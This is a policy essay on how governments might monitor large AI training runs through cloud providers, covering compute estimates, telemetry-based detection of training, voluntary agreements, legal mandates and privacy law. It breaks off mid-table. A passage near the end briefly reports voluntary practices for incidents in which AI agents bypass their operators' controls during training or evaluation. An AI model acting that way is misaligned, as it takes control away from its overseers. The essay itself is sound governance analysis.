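# Monitoring large AI training runs: cooperation with cloud providers or regulation by law

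## What a cloud provider can see of a large training run

Monitoring large AI training runs means finding out who is training very large AI models, where, and with how much computing power. A training run is the computation in which a model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, learns from data. In each step, the chips pass a batch of data through the model, compute how far its output missed the target, trace the error back to the weights and adjust them slightly. This repeats for weeks or months, often on tens of thousands of chips. When the run ends, the company or group that trained the model, called the developer, can use it to produce answers, which is called inference.

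The size of a run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some rules apply only above a set amount, called the compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set it at 10^26. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. It also estimates that the first notable model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

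Governments want notice of large training runs mainly because they expect new capabilities and dangers to appear first in the models that use the most compute. Compute is a rough measure of risk, but a large run needs chips, buildings and electricity, which are hard to conceal and fairly easy to count. At present, authorities rely mostly on what developers report. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these reports may not always be reliable, since the incentives to obscure results are growing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari surveyed the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three rely on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical check.

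A cloud provider is a possible source for such a check because many developers rent the chips they train on. They rent because a cluster of this size costs a great deal before it produces anything, and large operators run chips more cheaply than small ones. In the most relevant form of renting, Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the provider supplies raw computing capacity and customers run their own software on it. The owner and the user can be different companies even at the largest data centers. In Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centers, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns Colossus 1, and Anthropic, a competitor, uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) began to track the users of AI chips separately from their owners for this reason. Other developers, including Google and Meta, train in their own data centers, where no outside provider is involved.

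### Agreement or law, provider or developer

Governments can ask cloud providers for help or require it. In cooperation, a provider agrees to monitor or share information without a legal duty to do so. A mandate is a legal duty to identify, record, report or refuse, backed by a penalty. A mandate can also apply to the developer instead of the provider. The three arrangements to compare are therefore cooperation by cloud providers, mandates on cloud providers, and mandates on developers.

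Whether cooperation is voluntary or required by law is a separate question from who cooperates, though the debate often merges the two. Executive Order 14110 put legal duties on both developers, who had to report their own large runs, and US cloud providers, who were to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a very large model. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates models by agreement with developers, so voluntary arrangements need not involve a cloud company. When a government does seek information from a cloud provider, whether by request or by law, it can get only what the provider can observe.

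### The layers of provider data

Cloud companies already collect a lot of information about their customers for billing, maintenance, fraud detection and legal compliance. Heim and colleagues sorted this information into layers, using published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their assessment.

| Layer | Examples | What it supports | How hard it is to falsify |
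|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Legal name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Customers can fake much of it |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | A ceiling on compute; whether a large run was possible | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Kind of job; estimate of compute | Possible, probably at a cost in efficiency |
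| Chip and server measurements | Core activity, memory traffic, operation counters | Kind of job; closer estimate of compute | Possible, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Code and data | Program, settings, training data | Which model, which data, which tests | The provider normally has no access |

A cloud provider can check a customer's identity much as banks do in their know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover who a customer is and who owns or controls it. The provider starts with names, tax numbers, bank details and the locations from which people log in. A determined customer can falsify many of these, so Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the banks' "enhanced due diligence" for the largest accounts, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the ultimate owner. This is practical because few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run. Even a perfect identity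 check would not reveal what the customer is computing.

Billing records are the hardest to fake because the provider creates them. The provider assigns the chips, connects them and charges for the hours, so a customer cannot use 40,000 networked chips that the provider did not allocate. The records also include the type of network between the servers, which helps identify large training runs because they need very fast links and many smaller jobs do not.

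Cluster measurements come from the equipment around the chips. Chips draw more power when they are working, but not in strict proportion to the operations they perform, so a provider has to calibrate the relation for each device. Network traffic provides evidence, which billing does not, of whether servers are working together. If thousands of servers exchange data in a regular pattern, they are probably working on the same job, and if they exchange none, they are probably working on separate ones.

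Chips contain counters for operations and memory traffic. Heim and colleagues expect core activity to stay roughly constant during training and to vary with user demand during inference. The use of low-precision arithmetic helps distinguish AI from most scientific computing. A provider's access to these counters depends on the contract. On a "bare metal" service, the customer controls all the software on the server, and the provider may be able to monitor only the network and the power supply. It would also be unusual today for a provider to count an individual customer's operations in detail, and its terms of service would need to cover this clearly. The most direct evidence of training would be changes to the weights in memory, but no provider can currently observe these.

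By design, cloud providers do not normally see customers' code or data, and their contracts let them look only to keep the system healthy or when the law compels it. A provider cannot determine which dataset a developer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, just from outer layers such as power use and network traffic. This is a problem for some rules. Executive Order 14110, for example, had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that could let customers prove chosen facts while hiding the rest, may eventually narrow this gap.

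### Compute accounting

The firmest inference a provider can draw is about quantity. Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer or a job has used, and its basic formula is a multiplication:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the share of that maximum the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

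A training run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 90 days at 34% utilization would need about 38,000 NVIDIA H100s, which are widely used AI chips. An H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision is about 989 trillion operations per second. At 34% utilization, it performs about 336 trillion useful operations per second, or about 2.6 × 10^21 over 90 days.

Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000, assuming the same chip, 90 days and 34% utilization. They don't state the chip's peak speed, but their figure implies about 630 trillion operations per second. If the peak is really 989 trillion, their figure implies a utilization of only 22%. The gap between the two estimates doesn't affect their argument, since either number leaves very few possible customers. But it would matter a good deal to a provider deciding whether it has to report a reservation of 45,000 chips.

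The provider knows three of the four factors. The number of chips and the hours come from billing, and the peak speed comes from the manufacturer. The fourth, utilization, is uncertain. A cautious provider could assume 100% utilization to get an upper limit on the customer's compute. At 16-bit precision, a customer with fewer than about 13,000 H100s for 90 days cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP on them. The H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so training in 8-bit numbers would halve the number of chips needed. For customers who would reach 10^26 FLOP at 100% utilization but not at a realistic rate, whether they reached it depends on how well they used the chips.

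Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, which the provider calculates from the hardware it has allocated, from an empirical one, which is estimated from chip counters, memory traffic or power use. The empirical estimate is more precise, but it is still an upper bound for any single job, because some of the operations may have belonged to other work. A customer can use the same amount of compute to train one large model, to train ten small ones or to run inference for millions of users. Ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP add up to 10^26 FLOP, but none of them crosses a 10^26 threshold.

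Colossus 1 had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count. On the assumptions above, a cluster of that size needs about five weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP. A provider that waits for the total to pass that threshold may learn of the run only when it is nearly over, so the rate of use deserves attention as well as the total.

### Workload classification

To learn what a customer used its computing power for, a provider needs workload classification, which means inferring from technical data what kind of job is running. The crudest method uses only the customer's order, since someone who rents tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run. A finer method looks for a pattern of activity typical of training. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to show steady chip activity,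 regular communication between servers and little traffic to the internet. Engineers can write such criteria by hand or train a machine-learning classifier on labeled examples.

Policy papers on such classifiers often cite an accuracy of 95%, a figure based on data from the MIT SuperCloud, a research computing cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released monitoring records for 3,430 jobs that the researchers had run and labeled. The jobs covered ten neural network architectures, including image recognizers, two language models and four networks for graph-structured data. All ran on NVIDIA V100 chips, which are two generations older than the H100. The chip records included seven readings, such as utilization, memory use, temperature and power. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald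 and colleagues (2022) split each record into windows, calculated the average and spread of each window, and fed these to standard classifiers. The best classifier identified the right network at least 95% of the time.

This result is narrower than the policy literature suggests, because every labeled job was a training job. The classifiers learned to tell one network from another, not to tell training from inference or scientific computing. Heim and colleagues describe the result as distinguishing AI workloads across ten architectures, which is close to the original. Ansari describes it as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, which neither of the MIT papers tested. The result also calls for caution because many jobs used several chips, and Weiss and colleagues divided the data into training and test sets by chip record. They don't describe keeping all the records of one job in the same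 set, so the classifiers may have been trained on near-copies of their test cases.

Heim and colleagues also questioned whether such figures would hold in a commercial data center. Researchers who run the jobs themselves tend to use standardized software and datasets, unlike real customers. The studies covered few hardware configurations and scales. Even if the figures held, a 5% error rate may be too high, given the possible consequences of a provider wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

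Experiments from 2026 come closer to the question a regulator would ask. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded the built-in sensors of nine NVIDIA chip models once a second during 1,404 runs, which included training, inference and unrelated work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, recognizing 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work. On undisguised jobs, it also scored above 99% on chip models absent from its training data, which partly answers the doubt about hardware variety. The doubt about scale remains, since no test used more than eight chips at once. The researchers again ran all the jobs themselves.

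Readings from a chip's own sensors pass through software, and whoever controls that software can forge them. This is the provider in ordinary cloud rental and the developer in its own data center. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and took five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They separated training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy from the current alone, on models the classifier had not been trained on. The weight-update step of training was especially recognizable because it is limited by memory, draws less power than the rest of the cycle, and does not occur in inference.

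Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single power meter for a whole facility could detect training instead. In a large run, the chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. The method tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows, provided that the meter took at least two readings a second. However, all the power data were simulated, and one job used nine-tenths of the simulated facility's computing power. Training would be harder to detect in a building with many customers of similar size. The method also detects the rhythm rather than training itself, so some ordinary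 periodic work, such as a large batch of inference jobs, can cause false alarms.

### False alarms

When reportable training runs are rare, most of the runs flagged by an accurate classifier can be false positives. Suppose a provider has 2,000 large reservations in a year, 40 of which involve a reportable run, and its classifier is right about 95% of the reservations in each group. It flags 38 of the 40 reportable runs and 98 of the other 1,960 reservations. Only 28% of those 136 flags are correct, so if the provider passed each one straight to the government, most of the reports would concern customers who had no reportable run.

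With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the same 2,000 reservations would yield about 40 correct flags and 60 false ones. This is a clear improvement, but most flags would still be false. The calculation also favors the classifier by assuming that it recognizes reportable runs, whereas the tests measured whether it recognizes training of any size. If a customer trained many small models, the classifier would correctly detect training, but the resulting report would be a mistake.

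Compute accounting helps with both problems if it is done before classification. Suppose billing records show that only 200 of the 2,000 reservations were large enough to reach the threshold, and all 40 reportable runs are among them. Billing data, which customers can hardly falsify, then rules out the other 1,800 reservations. Applied to the remaining 200, the 95% classifier still finds 38 of the reportable runs but now raises only eight false flags.

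Longer observation also reduces errors. The published error rates mostly refer to windows of seconds or minutes, while a large run lasts for weeks. When Kimpson and colleagues pooled the windows of a whole simulated day, they could hold false alarms to about 0.1% per run, which would be about two of the 1,960 innocent reservations. But pooling only removes errors that vary from one window to the next, so it doesn't help when a customer's ordinary work resembles training all day.

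For such cases, Heim and colleagues propose that the provider ask customers to declare what they intend to run, check the declaration against the measurements, and follow up where the two disagree or the classifier is unsure. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of such a check on one H200 running a small language model. The monitor learned the electrical signature of the declared work, which was inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of undeclared training on the test day and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if every chip in a 38,000-chip cluster had its own monitor with that false alarm rate, the provider would receive more than 4,000 false alarms an hour and would have to combine the signals before acting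 on any of them. The declaration must also be complete. When Kimpson left idling out of the recorded signatures, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

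## The case for working with cloud providers by agreement

One argument for cooperation is that a government would have to approach only a few companies. Only a small number of cloud providers can rent out tens of thousands of chips on one fast network, and few customers can pay for them. Heim and colleagues estimate that training runs on this scale cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The providers also already hold most of the relevant records, so officials could ask for a summary instead of building their own monitoring system.

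Both points support a legal duty equally well, and Heim and colleagues use them to argue for one. The main advantage of an agreement is speed, since a provider can change its standard contract in weeks. In January 2021, President Trump's Executive Order 13984 called for rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the Commerce Department did not publish a proposed rule until late January 2024 (Institute for Security and Technology, *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers*, 2025). At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, the training compute of leading models increases about 125-fold in three years.

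Agreements are also easier to revise. A regulation that prescribed one detection method, such as looking for a once-a-second rhythm in power draw, could become obsolete when developers changed how their chips exchange results. A provider can retrain its classifier without seeking approval. Google, which rents out chips and trains its own models, makes the general argument in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which describes frontier AI as "moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy."

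In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that mandatory or duplicate reporting might reduce the amount and quality of information developers share. They also worried that developers would run fewer tests for dangerous capabilities if they feared how officials would use the results. These concerns are plausible for test results and plans, which a developer can choose not to produce or explain. They apply much less to billing records, which a cloud provider creates anyway.

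### How a voluntary scheme would work

A scheme could combine the provider checks that Heim and colleagues describe with the reports that Mulani and Whittlestone wanted developers to send to the UK government. The provider would add a clause to its terms of service that applies only to customers whose reservations could reach the compute threshold at full utilization. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that means about 13,000 H100s for 90 days, or half as many for twice as long. The clause would require these customers to declare any large training run in advance, and to let the provider check the declaration and pass specified facts to a named government body.

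Mulani and Whittlestone's proposed "training run report" is an example of what a declaration might contain. The compute details would be the total operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, the network connecting them, and the hardware's location and provider. Developers would send a first version, ideally at least a month before training, and fuller versions during training and around deployment. Mulani and Whittlestone gave the cloud provider no role, but the report would name the provider, so officials could ask it for the same figures and compare them.

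The provider would then check the customer's identity and compare the declaration with its own records. Suppose a customer reserves 40,000 H100s for 90 days and declares a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold. The provider can tell from billing records on the first day that these chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations at full utilization, so it should monitor their use. At 34% utilization, the chips pass the declared total after about 34 days and the threshold after about 86. A provider that reads the chip counters, or infers the total from power draw, therefore has about seven weeks to ask the customer about the excess before the total reaches the threshold. The explanation may be innocent, for example that the customer finished the declared run early and started a second one.

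The provider would send the government an agreed set of facts, such as the start of a declared run, its running total, its end, and any discrepancy the customer could not explain. The office that receives these reports could be small. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a policy manager and two technical experts. They also proposed that only a few trusted staff be able to read unredacted reports, because a leak could help a developer's competitors.

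If a customer refused to declare a training run or gave a false account of it, the provider could stop the run by suspending the customer's account under the contract. Developers save copies of the weights as they train, so the customer could resume elsewhere, but it would first have to find tens of thousands of networked chips at short notice. The threat of suspension is therefore serious if the provider is willing to carry it out. But the provider would lose revenue from one of its largest customers, perhaps to a competitor that asks fewer questions, and a purely voluntary scheme would not prevent it from ignoring the violation.

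### What companies have proposed and done

Microsoft's policy blueprint *Governing AI* (May 2023) drew on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for banks, which require them to build a risk profile of each customer and watch for suspicious transactions. Microsoft proposed an equivalent for AI called KY3C, under which companies would know the cloud infrastructure a model runs on, the customers who use it and the content it generates. In the trade magazine Technology Record (2023), Microsoft made a voluntary commitment to work with customers to apply KY3C as part of its AI Assurance Program. But it also described KY3C as imposing "certain obligations," and the banking rules behind the idea are law. The blueprint is good evidence that a large cloud company considers customer checks workable, but it gives less support to the idea that Microsoft wanted to leave them voluntary.

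The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives that advises the US president, explicitly objected to compulsion. In December 2022, the White House asked it what voluntary actions cloud companies, internet providers and others could take against foreign hackers who use US infrastructure. While the committee worked on its answer, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (2023), the Commerce Department was preparing its customer identification rule. The department hoped that criminals would avoid services that required identification. According to The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure*, the committee thought the requirement was unlikely to reduce abuse by malicious foreign actors and would probably cause harm. It wanted a central government strategy that combined many measures,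 as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *NSTAC report details abuse of domestic infrastructure findings and recommendations* explains.

This objection is stronger for hackers than for AI developers. A hacker can do a lot of damage from a few cheap servers rented under a stolen name, and a provider would have to check many ordinary customers to find one. A developer needs thousands of times as much hardware for months and normally negotiates its contract with the provider's staff. This makes a false identity harder to maintain, and checks aimed at developers would affect few customers. The committee's members also had an interest in the outcome, since companies like theirs would have had to carry out the checks.

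The Commerce Department's proposed rule left some room for agreement. A provider could be exempted from the identification requirement if it ran its own program to deter abuse. *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes the Institute for Security and Technology's work on a "consortium" version, in which providers would run such a program together. A consortium could help with the problem of competitors that ask fewer questions, because its members would all ask the same ones. This cooperation would not be purely voluntary, since providers would join partly to escape a legal duty.

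Google's 2026 paper proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. It is partly modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US stockbrokers. Its board would consist of industry representatives and independent directors, and it could pay market salaries to attract experts. A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google accepts 10^26 FLOP as an initial criterion, but considers compute a poor measure of risk and wants to replace it soon with a test of capabilities. Members would publish safety frameworks, undergo annual audits and confirm, before releasing a materially new model, that they had followed their frameworks.

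It is unclear how voluntary Google's plan would be. Google's president of global affairs wrote of "voluntary audits" in the launch post, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), but the paper's examples are bodies that write and enforce binding rules. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also published a similar plan on July 14, 2026, and that three days later Bloomberg described a related proposal under review at the White House. Google's plan leaves a gap in monitoring training runs because the confirmation comes just before release, when training is already over. It also gives cloud providers no role, even though they could check whether a company had crossed 10^26 FLOP.

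Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has gone further in practice. The *Financial Times* reported in November that in the summer of 2026 Nvidia began telling cloud companies they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China to keep buying its chips. According to TechRadar's summary of the report, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, sales staff and regional managers told companies about the condition verbally, and it applied worldwide but only to future contracts. Nvidia had also cut the number of Asian companies approved to buy its AI chips by more than half that year. The company neither confirmed nor denied the report to the news agency AFP, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

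Nvidia, a private company, changed the terms for cloud providers around the world in a few months, without any rulemaking. A Singapore-based provider told reporters that strict application of the condition would hurt its business. As a model for monitoring, however, the condition has defects. It concerns where customers come from, not what they compute, so a cloud company could meet it while hosting a very large undeclared training run. Nvidia gave the condition verbally, so outsiders can't establish exactly what it requires. Accounts differ even on whether it is measured by revenue, services or the share of chips rented out.

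It is also hard to separate from the law. Washington was already pressing for tighter control of Chinese access to US chips, and on November 16 the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licenses for overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The private condition predated the rule by months, but chip sellers told cloud companies to exclude Chinese customers altogether only after the announcement, as Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, citing CNBC.

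### Agreements with developers

The nearest working examples of cooperation are agreements between the US government and developers. None lets officials routinely observe a training run before it ends, though some come close.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with the companies that make them. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. CAISI said in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased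 models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the model can do.

This is considerable access for a voluntary program, and it shows that competing companies will share sensitive products with a government office they trust. But the announced purpose is to test models before and after public release. NIST mentions no commitment by developers to disclose when a training run starts, where it happens or how much compute it uses. Microsoft and Google are also large cloud providers, but they take part as developers and have not agreed to report on their customers.

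Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), extends this approach. It creates a category of "covered frontier models," which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order contains no compute threshold. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers could do the following:

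- ask the government whether a model "under development" belongs in the category;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The length of access was negotiated. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order also bars reading the section as authority for compulsory licensing. As an article in Just Security points out, Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing by executive order anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

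Because the order refers to models "under development", it comes closer than the CAISI agreements to giving the government a view of training in progress. A developer could ask officials halfway through a run how they would classify the model. But asking is voluntary and the order sets no deadline, so a developer can wait until the model is finished without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

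The framework itself might ask for more, but the administration has kept it secret. Officials finalized it in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it was still unpublished on October 13 (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Secrecy also makes planning harder for developers. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run is complete, whether the government will review the model. That is difficult when the test is a classified measure of capabilities, and would be easy with a published compute figure.

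Some critics doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only," and De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. That suspicion is reasonable, given that the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to its models in June. If so, the high level of participation is weaker evidence of cooperation's appeal than its supporters would like.

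On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord that covers training directly. Companies that train frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment," according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). An internal team and an outside auditor are to check these controls and report to an independent committee of the company's board. The information therefore stays with the company and its auditor, and the government has no agreed right to see it. Most of these arrangements are also not yet in place. On December 3, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration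 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for cases in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Officials might then learn of a training run while it is under way, but only if the developer noticed the problem and chose to report it.

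### The Stored Communications Act

A developer that joins such an agreement is free to give the US government its own records, but a cloud provider that volunteers a customer's records may violate the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act prohibits companies that offer a "remote computing service" to the public from knowingly giving a government agency records or other information about a customer unless an exception applies (18 U.S.C. 2702(a)(3)). Customers can sue over violations.

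The Act defines a remote computing service as one that provides computer storage or processing to the public by means of an electronic communications system. Congress was thinking of businesses, such as hospitals and banks, that sent their data to outside companies for processing. Renting chips over the internet to train a model also fits this definition. A named customer's chip hours, power draw and payment details would therefore be protected records, even though none reveals what is in the customer's files.

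The least certain part of the definition is "to the public." The definition does not cover a company such as Meta when it trains its own models in its own data centers, because there is no outside customer. A data center that a provider builds for a single developer under a negotiated lease is a harder case. The provider could argue that it is leasing equipment to one partner rather than offering a public service, but relying on that argument to hand over records would be risky.

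Most of the Act's exceptions are a poor fit for routine monitoring. A provider may disclose records in an emergency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay, but the start of a large training run would hardly show such a danger by itself. A provider may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property, for example when a customer pays with stolen cards, but a customer who pays for a large run and conceals its purpose has not obviously harmed the provider. Investigators can use subpoenas and court orders, but these compel disclosure, and they suit inquiries into particular customers better than regular reporting.

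Aggregated data is a partial solution. A provider could probably tell the government how many chips all its customers together used for training in a quarter, since that figure is not about any one customer. This would help officials follow national trends, but it would not show them who was training what. With so few large customers, even a total may reveal information about one of them. For example, if a provider has only one customer with more than 13,000 chips, a total for customers above that threshold would reveal that customer's usage.

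A provider could also send billing totals to a private industry body of the kind Google proposes, because the Act's restriction on sharing customer records applies to disclosure to government agencies. The provider's contracts and other privacy laws would still have to allow this. The arrangement would be harder to defend legally if the body simply forwarded the records to the government, since a court might then treat it as the government's agent.

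Customer consent is the best answer. The Act permits disclosure with lawful consent, and the declaration clause in the terms of service could include it. Consent is more convincing in a negotiated contract that lists the records and names the receiving agency than in a general privacy policy that few customers read. It would also bind a customer that later lied about its work, since the customer would have agreed to disclosure when it signed. Consent is harder to secure when a broker rents chips and passes them on to a developer, because the broker can consent for its own account but the provider may know nothing about the developer. Relying on consent also weakens the claim that cooperation can start at once. A provider can put the clause into new contracts immediately, but a developer that has already reserved chips for several years would have to agree to an amendment.

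## The case for legal duties on cloud providers

If the law required every provider to act against hidden training runs, a customer suspended by one provider would have less to gain by moving to another. Congress could also add an exception to the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure, so that providers could report large training runs. The Act already has a similar exception for child sexual abuse material, which US providers must report when they find it on their systems.

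In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to identify the customers who use the most compute, keep records on them, report the suspicious ones and refuse the prohibited ones. Heim and colleagues, including Egan, expanded the idea a year later in *Governing Through the Cloud*, so the two papers are best read as stages of a single argument.

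### A second source of evidence

The main argument for legal duties is that a provider can check what a developer reports. Suppose a developer reports a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below a threshold of 10^26, and the provider's bills show that the developer rented 50,000 H100s for 100 days. At full utilization, those chips could have performed about 4.3 × 10^26 operations, so the developer's figure implies a utilization of 21%. At the 34% that Heim and colleagues assume, the total would have been about 1.5 × 10^26. The bills don't prove that the developer lied, but the regulator could ask whether utilization was really that low, and chip counters or power data could help to answer that.

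The same records help when a developer doesn't report a training run. If a powerful new model appears and no one has reported training it, a regulator could ask the few providers with enough chips whether they hosted the run. Heim and colleagues compare this to a selective tax audit.

A provider's independence depends on its relationship with the developer. Some of the largest customers are also business partners of their providers, as OpenAI is of Microsoft and Anthropic is of Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues would also apply the same duties to developers that train in their own data centers, so that they could not avoid the duties by describing their computing use as internal. The government would still rely on these companies to report on themselves.

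The provider can also cut off a customer at any time, because a rented chip stays in the provider's building. A company that exports a chip can't take it back or control what the buyer does with it. Because providers keep this control, Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese companies' use of US cloud services. They expected a ban to reduce US providers' market share and push China toward its own chips, while supervised renting would let officials restrict only the largest or most worrying uses.

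### From threshold to refusal

Egan and Heim's scheme starts with a threshold for the total operations a customer uses. They suggested initially setting it at about the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a level only a handful of models had reached. Government and industry would then review the threshold regularly. They might lower it if more efficient algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, or raise it if defenses against misuse improved.

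The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Most large customers would complete the checks much earlier, when they negotiated their contracts. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

The threshold applies to a customer's total compute, which can exceed that of any single run. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total, including trial runs and revisions, can be two to four times the compute of its final training run. With a threshold of 10^26, a developer whose final run took 4 × 10^25 could therefore have to complete the checks. This does little harm if the only result is an identity check, but it would matter more if the provider had to tell the government that every such customer had trained a model above the threshold.

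Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers would use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, when only a few companies trained models of this size. But training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so more customers will come near a fixed threshold, and the government would have to keep raising it for borderline cases to stay rare.

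To verify a customer's identity, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. For each owner, it would record a birth date, nationality, home address and official identification number. It would check these details against government registries, ask what the compute was for, and investigate any company the customer sublet it to.

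After that, the provider would keep records of every decision to grant or refuse compute above the threshold. It would also watch for changes, such as a customer buying far more capacity than its stated project needed, or usage that looked like training from a customer that had declared inference. Egan and Heim wanted the provider to work only from high-level data, such as chip-hours and how the customer's chips were networked, without looking at code or training data.

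The reporting duty is narrower than it may seem. The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government, not every customer above the threshold. The warning signs could include:

- an entry on a US sanctions or export-control list;
- owners, directors or large data flows in a country of concern;
- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for much more compute than developers of leading models typically use.

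A well-known US company training its next model might match none of these, in which case the provider would not tell the government about the run. The scheme would therefore need another rule requiring notice of all large training runs. Heim and colleagues come closer to this, suggesting that regulators might require providers to report large runs proactively.

In the last step, providers would deny compute to some customers. Egan and Heim wanted export rules to require providers to get a license before supplying above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that violated it. If Congress later made safety practices mandatory, providers could also check that customers followed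 them before granting access.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's possible duties into four roles and assess how far providers could perform them in 2024.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects data centers, networks and customers' model weights | Adequate against opportunistic attackers, not against well-resourced experts |
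| Record keeper | Stores information on who used how much compute | High, since providers already do much of this |
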